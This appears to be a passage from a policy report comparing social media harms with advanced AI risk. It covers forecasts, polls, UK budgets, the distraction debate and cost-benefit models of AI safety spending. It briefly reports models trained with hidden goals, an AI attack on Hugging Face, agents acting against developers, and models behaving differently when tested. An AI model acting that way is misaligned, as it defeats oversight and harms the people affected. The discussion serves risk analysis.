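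Suppose a country can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and each unrepaired harm lowers that limit by 5. After nine harms the limit is 55, and the country collapses under a shock of 60. An inquiry would blame the final shock, although the country would have survived it a few years earlier. If the country instead repairs harms as fast as they occur, the limit stays at 100 and it survives the shock.

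This could happen gradually, as people hand over their work and decisions to AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, rulers could neglect the public with less harm to themselves. People might find the change hard to reverse because each step, such as replacing the staff of a call centre or a tax office, would have saved money.

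A small group could also use AI to seize power. Dictators have always depended on officers and officials who might refuse an order, but an army or civil service of AI systems might never refuse. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related danger they call tampering, in which someone trains a model to serve hidden goals. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden goals in experiments, but nobody knows whether someone could do this undetected in a system that a government relied on.

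There is little direct evidence for any of this. Some studies have found that relying on AI weakens critical thinking, and that people tend to trust its output too readily. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, though others found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Such harms may be real but still far from a collapse. It is doubtful that they reinforce one another faster than people can repair them. Societies often repair damage through courts, elections and strikes, and nobody has measured whether AI is weakening those remedies.

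If Kasirzadeh is right, treating social media and advanced AI as competing for attention makes less sense. Damage to public debate from social media feeds would reduce how much harm a society can withstand, as would damage from AI, and work on either would help a society survive both. But her argument can make any social problem look like a threat to civilisation, so it needs evidence that particular harms combine.

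### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project expects change soonest. In its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of that schedule, based on METR's findings at Anthropic.

Larger groups have given much later dates, but for more demanding milestones. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). It had run a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in 2022.

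| Survey | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers? | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will machines be able to take over every occupation? | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | If AGI arrives before 2100, when will it arrive? | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
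| AI Impacts, 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |

The 2026 panel used "AGI" to mean AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Halving that gives a typical expert's estimate of roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Citing only the year 2050 would make the panel seem more confident than it was.

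The answers to the AI Impacts survey show how unstable such opinions are. Working AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they could take over every occupation, though a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. They also gave twice the probability of disaster when the question mentioned people losing control of AI. These researchers know the technology but have no proven skill at predicting its effects on society. Superforecasters have a record of forecasting, but mostly on questions about the next few months or years.

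AI abilities have so far advanced more in line with the faster forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe, which depends on what people do about these systems as well as on how able they are. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still differed on that probability by a factor of eight after months of exchanging arguments.

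### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, whose work on feeds appeared earlier, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think most of these forecasts start from a mistaken view of technological change. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that a new method changes the world only after people have built useful products with it, organisations have adopted them and industries have rearranged their work. Each stage limits how fast the change can happen. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

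Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. Even a very capable system may have no power to do harm unless people give it some. They expect organisations to be cautious about doing so, because companies that trust unreliable systems with important work lose money and face lawsuits. They think the best defences against misuse are outside the model, such as email filters and better-protected computers, and they favour resilience over measures aimed at superintelligent machines.

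Some later evidence fits their account. Bengio and colleagues cite a US survey in which reported use of AI ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that record test scores won't by themselves persuade American companies to hand over control. When METR's November update found models weak on open-ended work, Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America.

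Other figures suggest faster change. The share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, and AI has spread faster than the internet and the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that employees can use a chatbot to polish emails without changing how their company is organised.

Members of the AI Futures Project raise a more serious objection, that AI could speed up its own development inside a few companies even if the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed gives this some support, as does the attack on Hugging Face. The model most responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so caution among hospitals and banks could not have stopped it. Slow adoption limits harms that depend on wide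 use, such as mass unemployment, but offers little protection against systems that are dangerous inside the laboratory.

The incident also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because its causes included ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies, such as shared passwords, alerts that staff misjudged and a test that resumed too soon. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree about how soon it could arrive.

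### How the evidence differs from that on social media

Researchers can observe political hostility and teenagers' distress directly, but they disagree about how much social media causes them. With advanced AI, they can measure dangerous abilities under controlled conditions, but the worst harm remains a prediction. Cyberattacks fall between these two cases because they are already happening, but how much AI contributes to them is disputed.

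Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about social media. Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment on quitting Facebook in 2020, and it was still informative about people's moods when they published it in 2025. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial gained access to two new models during its eight weeks, and the companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A sound study that takes two years may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

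Tests of AI have another weakness that studies of feeds lack. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. A recommender system gives an auditor the same ranking it would give anyone else with the same history. Good test results are therefore less reassuring for AI than a good audit would be for a feed.

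The evidence for the three dangers is not equally strong. It is strongest for cyberattacks, where there are both controlled tests and a real break-in. For biological weapons, there is good evidence that AI has the knowledge, but no good evidence yet that it gets a novice through the laboratory work. AI agents have acted against their developer's intentions, but nobody has demonstrated the abilities they would need to escape a determined effort to stop them. Gradual damage has the least evidence, and it may be the hardest to test in time because its early stages would look much like the ordinary problems of any new technology.

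## How attention is divided now, and whether the two concerns compete

Nobody tracks in one place how much effort goes into social media harms and how much into advanced AI. Polls, laws and budgets each give partial evidence, and the best figures come from the United States and Britain. Americans so far judge social media more harshly than AI, and British law covers social media far more fully. British public spending on the two differs less.

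### What people worry about

In early 2026 the polling company YouGov asked Americans the same questions about several technologies. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 53% thought social media had affected society for the worse, and 43% thought AI had. Slightly more saw a good effect from AI (29%) than from social media (26%).

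Opinions were closer when people judged the effect on their own lives. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 30% of all 2,177 respondents called social media's effect negative, and 26% said the same of AI. But more people chose "very negative" for AI (14%) than for social media (11%).

YouGov asked what the effects "have been". Someone who thinks AI has done little harm so far but could cause a disaster within ten years might well answer "neither positive nor negative". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in the same month about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, and more of them expected it to be bad than good. That question covered only AI, so it can't be used to rank the two concerns. Social media therefore comes out as the greater concern in YouGov's like-for-like comparison partly because the Pollster asked only about effects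 so far.

Social media is among American parents' top concerns about children's health. In Mott Poll's *Top health concerns for 2025* (2025), 75% called it a big problem for children and teenagers, the same share as for screen time. The full ranking (Mott Poll, 2025) has school violence at 54% and doesn't have AI in the top ten, though parents could only rate the topics the poll's designers included.

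Many voters may not separate the two concerns, since several of the same companies develop advanced AI and run social media platforms. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters see big technology companies as a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35% in 2019.

People's worries about AI are also mostly about ordinary life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners who want rules for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) therefore have a good reason to talk about children, as campaigners against Instagram do.

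### What lawmakers have passed

By the autumn of 2026, the British Parliament had passed at least two acts that put safety duties on online platforms: the Online Safety Act of 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act, which became law at the end of April 2026. It had passed none written specifically for frontier AI. According to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*, the Crime and Policing Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent. It also lets the government bring more generative AI services under the Online Safety Act.

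Britain has dealt with platforms mainly through law and with frontier AI mainly through expertise, by way of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no power to order a company to change a model. A count of acts therefore understates Britain's attention to advanced AI. It also doesn't show how slowly an act takes effect. According to the UK government's *Communications Act 2003 fourteenth report*, extra duties for some categories of online service, including the largest, are due to come into force in 2027, four years after Parliament passed the act.

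Counting laws is also difficult because some concern both AI and child safety. In September and October 2025, California's governor signed one law on frontier AI, SB 53, and at least three on children's online safety, which require warning labels on social media, age signals from app stores and devices, and safeguards in companion chatbots. Of these four laws, three are about child safety and one is about AI if the chatbot law counts as child safety, but there are two of each if it counts as AI. Much of the new legislation falls in this overlap, because children now use both kinds of product and legislators find it easier to agree about children than about almost anything else in technology.

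### What governments spend

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. News reports said its online safety budget rose from £71m to £92m in a year. Ofcom's annual report for 2025/26 confirms those figures but also gives two other sets, one for actual spending and one for a narrower budget line. The AISI figures come from spending plans that the British science ministry published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025).

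| Work | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom online safety, actual cost | £71.6m (2024/25) | £88.8m (2025/26) |
| Ofcom online safety, budget | £71m (2024/25) | £92m (2025/26) |
| Ofcom online safety, narrower budget line | £66.0m (2024/25) | £72.6m (2025/26) |
| AISI, planned budget | £66m (2025/26) | £60m a year (2026/27 to 2029/30) |

Britain's actual cost of regulating online safety in 2025/26 was about £1.35 for every £1 it planned to spend on AISI. On the narrower line, the ratio was £1.10 to £1. Ofcom's costs rose by 24% in a year, while AISI's budget is due to fall by 9% and then stay flat. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60m budgeted for 2029/30 will buy what about £55m bought in 2025/26. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations, and it treats all its figures as a guide that may change.

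Australia leans further towards online safety. Its 2023 federal budget raised base funding for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to A$42.5m a year. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set aside A$29.9m in total to establish an AI safety institute.

These budgets are a poor measure of how seriously a country takes each problem. Ofcom regulates a great many services, and its online safety work covers terrorism, fraud, pornography and child abuse images as well as social media feeds. AISI studies a small number of very capable models. A fair comparison would include police time, the intelligence agencies' work on AI and university research on both subjects. It would also exclude much of Ofcom's work, such as dealing with search engines that link to scams, because that has little to do with the harms of social media.

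The two bodies also no longer draw on the same money. Until this year Ofcom paid for online safety out of fees for the use of radio spectrum, most of which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, but now large platforms pay. As technology secretary, Kendall (2025) confirmed in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that companies earning money from online services should cover the cost of regulating them. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains that providers owe a fee if they have at least £250m of worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of their services, unless they earn little in Britain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* puts the expected charge at 0.02% to 0.03% of that revenue, so a company with £10bn would pay £2m to £3m. Ofcom sent out the first invoices in October 2026. An extra £10m for Ofcom would therefore come from the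 platforms and would not directly reduce AISI's budget.

### What companies spend

Companies spend far more than all of this. Meta told American senators in January 2024 that it had spent about $5 billion on safety and security in the previous year, more than forty times Ofcom's annual cost. Meta chose what to count, and security spending protects the company as well as its users. Still, the figure shows that government budgets are a poor measure of the total effort.

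There is no good equivalent of Meta's dollar figure for frontier AI developers. OpenAI's published figure for its safety and alignment work is a growth rate, so the two can't be compared. Safety work is also harder to separate from other work in AI, since an engineer who makes a coding agent follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Outsiders therefore have little way to tell whether the companies with the most money and relevant staff are spending far more on AI safety than any government, or far less than they imply.

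### The distraction argument

Crowding out is the reduction of attention or money for one problem because another receives it. It can be written as a rate:

crowding out = −(change in effort on social media) / (extra effort on AI)

Suppose a parliamentary committee adds ten sessions on AI to its year, and its sessions on social media fall from twelve to eight as a result. The rate is 0.4, because four of the ten AI sessions replaced sessions on social media. The other six replaced sessions on other subjects or were extra sittings. If interest in AI instead makes members curious about technology in general, and social media sessions rise from twelve to fourteen, the rate is −0.2 and the two concerns reinforce each other.

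The main difficulty is showing that attention to AI caused the committee to lose interest in social media, because it might have lost interest anyway. To measure crowding out, a researcher has to know how much attention social media would have received without the extra attention to AI. Few of the people who argue about this have tried to find out.

Most of the argument has been about whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that fearmongering about existential risk is "not constructive". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Nick Clegg made a similar complaint about speculative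 predictions when he ran Meta's global affairs, though Meta had its own reasons to resist rules on powerful models.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
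- It lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the critics' premises. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding, to $25.2 billion in a single year, more simply than fear of extinction does, and that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. They add that academics and campaigners with nothing to sell are prominent in the debate, as well as executives. These objections are fair, but they mostly show that the critics lack evidence, not that they are wrong. One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about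 the risks of advanced AI.

Some of the critics' concern is about who gets to define the problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fear of extinction belongs largely to rich countries, and that neither it nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI does in poorer ones, such as Kenya, where people were already fighting over misinformation before chatbots arrived. The same article reports the British House of Lords' view that catastrophe cannot be ruled out, but is less likely than nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, and must not distract policymakers from them. The case for taking advanced AI seriously therefore includes both present and future harms, and a government could follow the Lords' advice and still spend a great deal on frontier models.

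### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

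Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate risks, those who read about it should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

The frightening headlines worked as intended. They raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on immediate harms were less tidy:

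| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The first row compares the third experiment with the first, and the other two rows compare it with the second. Only the +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing. The −0.42 had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not appear in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Even so, "do not distract" in the title slightly overstates the evidence, which shows no consistent distraction from one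 brief exposure.

In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present ones.

None of this tests social media directly. The immediate harms were all from AI, and readers who see a headline about one danger of AI may think of its other dangers, but a headline about rogue AI has no such link to Instagram. The researchers also asked participants how important other social issues were, which is closer to the question, but their article focuses on the ratings of AI.

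The larger limitation is that participants don't have to choose between concerns when they rate them. They can give ten out of ten to bias, extinction and job losses alike. Committees and foundations do have to choose, because their time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

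### Worry and attention are different

Psychologists call the idea that people can only worry so much the "finite pool of worry". The COVID-19 pandemic gave them a chance to test it, because it added a huge new fear to an older one, climate change. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before and during the pandemic for "Effect of 'finite pool of worry' and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions" (2021), and found that concern about the climate had not declined.

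Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention in "Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses" (2023). People who worried more about COVID-19 didn't worry less about the climate, but as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to the climate fell. That fits common experience, since people can be worried about two problems at once but can only deal with one at a time.

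If the same holds for technology, the headline experiments measured worry, which was the least likely to run out. Parents could stay just as worried about social media while newspapers, and then ministers, turned to AI. But the pandemic was an extreme case. It closed schools and filled the news for months, and no AI story has come close to that.

### What happened to grants and laws

The best natural test so far came in spring 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI training, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If attention to catastrophic risks draws support away from work on present harms, that work should have suffered soon afterwards.

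Funding for work on AI's present harms didn't fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33m over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The League's previous large grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Gebru's research institute received $1.1m over two years, compared with $1m over three years previously. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200m for work on present harms. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were also higher after the spring than before it.

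Present harms also remained part of policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The British government's AI Safety Summit is the best example of present harms getting less attention. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with present harms, which was a reasonable division of labour if those bodies did the work.

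This is weak evidence, because all AI funding was growing at the time, and a grant could have doubled and still been smaller than it would otherwise have been. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of these awards may reflect funders' views from before the spring. But the stronger warnings of 2023, that talk of extinction would leave nothing for anyone else, look wrong. Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was mistaken. He thinks campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have often helped each other unintentionally, and he gives Biden's order as an example.

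Some people who fear catastrophe have the opposite complaint. They say that arguments about bias and offensive content have made "safety" a partisan word in Washington, so officials who might have listened to a warning about cyberattacks dismiss it. No one has measured this effect well either.

Competition for staff time is easier to see. In *Making life safer online*, Griffiths (2026), the head of online safety at Ofcom, describes the trade-offs his group faces. It has to make companies comply with the duties already in force, put the rest of the Online Safety Act into effect, and prepare for new legislation at the same time. Ofcom hired temporary workers in 2024/25 to cover gaps in online safety skills, so money alone wouldn't have solved the problem quickly. If ministers use their new power to bring more chatbots under the act, the people who check Instagram's protections for teenagers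 may have to check chatbots as well.

Work on AI problems that resemble social media, such as chatbots that flatter or befriend children, is the most likely to crowd out work on social media because both need the same child psychologists, consumer lawyers and regulators. Work on preventing loss of control of AI needs different specialists, so it competes more with other technical work, including the well-paid job of making AI more capable.

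### Haidt's order of battles

Haidt is the best-known campaigner against children's use of social media, but he said in a news agency report carried by NDTV that he has long considered AI far more dangerous to children. He added that "if we can't win on social media, then it will be hopeless on AI."

He ranks AI as the greater danger to children but still wants to win on social media first. That makes sense if beating the platforms makes it easier to win on AI, because parents learn to organise, judges accept new arguments about product design, and politicians find out that voters reward them for acting. It makes less sense if the campaign exhausts those same people, since a parent who has spent eight years on a social media bill may have no energy left for one on AI.

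Events in 2026 give Haidt some support. Meta agreed that summer to an $18 billion settlement with American states that included changes to its platforms. The states' later suits against OpenAI followed the same pattern. NDTV's report suggests that AI companies were quicker to protect teenagers partly because they had watched what happened to social media. On this evidence, a win on social media carries over to chatbots.

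It applies less well to the rest of advanced AI. Experts in the same report say that even the protections in the Meta settlement would be hard to apply to AI, because young people use it differently. A time limit on a feed would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers. Haidt is also talking about children, so someone whose main fear is a cyberattack or a loss of control could agree with everything he says about Instagram and still object to waiting.

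### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that tested whether the two groups would act together. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and AI companies wanted one set of national rules, or none, instead of fifty sets of state rules. The Trump administration says that separate state rules could slow American companies and make them lose their lead in the global race.

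The moratorium would have blocked laws on chatbots and children along with laws on frontier models, so both camps had reason to oppose it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had worked for years on children's online safety, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety groups thought companies would use that condition to challenge the laws the compromise was supposed to exempt. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, arguing that Congress shouldn't block state laws before passing its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

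California passed its frontier AI law less than three months later. People who cared mainly about children had helped keep such a law possible, whether or not they had thought about loss of control. Governors and attorneys general of both parties also opposed the ban because it took power from the states, so child safety wasn't the only reason it failed.

The Trump administration changed its approach with an executive order in December 2025. It directed officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except for those protecting child safety. That exemption could split the alliance. Suppose 30 senators oppose a federal override mainly because of children, and 25 mainly because of frontier AI or states' rights. Together they have 55 of 100 votes, enough to defeat the bill, but if the exemption satisfies the first group, the other 25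 don't have enough votes to stop it.

In that situation, child safety groups would gain by accepting the exemption, and people who want state rules for frontier developers would lose their most popular allies. The two causes would become rivals even though neither had taken money or public sympathy from the other. The exemption failed to separate the two causes in 2025, largely because its wording was easy to distrust. Child safety groups would find a more clearly worded one harder to refuse.

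## Calculating how much to spend on an uncertain catastrophe

A finance minister with £100m to spend on AI and social media harms has to decide how to divide it. The usual rule in economics is to put money where the next pound prevents the most harm. Applying that rule to AI means estimating how much spending would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Why the bigger problem may not deserve the money

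Suppose one problem causes 1,000 units of harm a year and another causes 100. Another £10m would prevent 1 unit of the first, because nobody knows how to do much about it, and 5 units of the second. The money should go to the second problem, although the first is ten times as large. As the second problem's budget grows, its cheapest remedies run out, and each further £10m prevents less. Once the next £10m would prevent only 1 unit there too, moving money between the problems achieves nothing. The best division is the one at which:

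harm prevented by the next pound on problem A = harm prevented by the next pound on problem B

A large problem can deserve little extra money if it is hard to reduce or already well funded. Proof that AI could kill billions of people shows that an effective remedy would be valuable, but not that more money would produce one. Similarly, proof that social media makes millions of teenagers slightly unhappier doesn't show that a larger regulator would help them.

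### Jones's formula

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to calculate what share of its income a society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, places no value on future generations in this calculation, so the answer depends only on what living people would pay to stay alive.

Take a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The risk of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. Spending one more dollar on safety costs her whatever enjoyment that dollar would have bought. In return, she gets a slightly better chance of living out her life. She should keep spending until the two are equal:

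value of a dollar's consumption = (fall in δ from one more dollar) × (value of her remaining life)

Dividing both sides by the value of a dollar's consumption puts the value of her life into dollars. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c then gives:

x/c = (fall in δ from one more dollar × x/δ) × δ × (dollar value of her life/c)

The first bracket is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), so the result is:

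s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life in years of consumption

For the last term, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government is willing to spend, across many people's small risks, to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about $10 million. Average consumption per person was $56,000 in 2023, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones takes the risk to be 1% over two decades. For effectiveness he uses 0.01, which means that a 1% rise in spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Then:

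0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This is only a rough guide, because effectiveness changes with the amount spent. Jones therefore builds a fuller model with a risk of 1% over ten years. In this model, unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. People will be ten years older when the danger arrives, so the value of a life falls to about 120 years of consumption. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

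| Change to Jones's inputs | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average best level was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best in his model when:

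years of spending × share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × worth of removing all of it < 1

Eliminating the risk would be worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. Jones's main case therefore comes to 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cut-off. The result would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%, or 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective. Both are below the cut-off, so the money would be better spent on something else.

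### A doubt about the 15.8%

Jones's inputs don't seem to support spending as much as 15.8% of GDP. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP and, according to his results, cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Reducing the chance of losing something worth 120 years of consumption by 0.33 percentage points is worth about 0.4 years of consumption. Consumption equals GDP in his model before any spending on safety, so people would be paying about four times what the protection was worth to them.

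The likely cause is the 10 in the condition for zero spending. It represents the effect of ten years of spending, but the 1 on the other side appears to represent the cost of a single year. If both sides cover the same period, the main case comes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount is zero. With a risk of 5%, a common answer among AI researchers, the corrected calculation gives about 8% of GDP a year. The best budget can therefore be zero or more than most countries spend on defence, depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

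The 1.8% figure has a similar problem. Because it is measured in years of consumption, it seems to mean a single payment of 1.8% of one year's income, or about 0.18% a year if a country spreads it over ten years. For the United States, that would still be about $56bn a year.

In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100bn, was easy to justify. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends at least 1%, more than $310bn a year, and quotes him as saying that he can't give the exact number but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That last claim could be right even if the model's large percentages are wrong, because it requires only that some cheap projects reduce the risk a little.

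### What Covid does and doesn't show

Jones also compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The American economy lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or so is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it might be worthwhile. If anything, the stakes are higher with AI, since extinction would kill everyone, while Covid mostly killed old people.

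The pandemic response is good evidence that rich societies will give up a lot to avoid death, but Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% of GDP was the right amount. The 0.3% figure also counts people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the spending prevented. During the pandemic, governments could watch infections fall after people stayed at home and adjust the rules within weeks. A government that spent 4% of GDP on AI safety might see nothing happen for ten years and be unable to tell whether the spending had worked or the danger had never been real.

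### The case without future generations

Some philosophers argue for spending to avert catastrophes because extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that if those lives count fully, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for even a minuscule reduction in the risk, which no democracy would accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for roads and pollution, justifies much more spending than now but also sets a limit on it.

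They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives each American about a 1% risk of dying in one, which they say is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400bn over ten years and, in their judgement, cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

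0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646bn

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses. The last line reduces the benefit by 7% a year because the benefit arrives later than the cost. Both choices lower the package's estimated benefit, which still exceeds its cost. About 80% of the benefit, $517bn, would go to Americans who are already alive.

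The arithmetic is sound, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would fail their conservative test if the true reduction were below about 0.062 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which is about eight times that threshold.

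Most of the $400bn would go on pandemics, and at most $10bn on AI safety and governance. The calculation doesn't show that this $10bn is worth spending by itself. But on the same valuation, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000, so the AI part is easier to justify than the whole package.

Shulman and Thornley also expect the returns on spending to fall steeply, because safeguards partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus gets loose and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would cut the combined risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halved the second would do the same on its own, but if the laboratories were already safer, it would only cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.25%. This is why they think spending based on ordinary cost-benefit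 analysis would remove nearly as much of the danger as a policy that put future generations first.

### Comparing £100m with £100m

The following comparison is an illustration. Its inputs are assumptions that anyone can change, and most of them are guesses.

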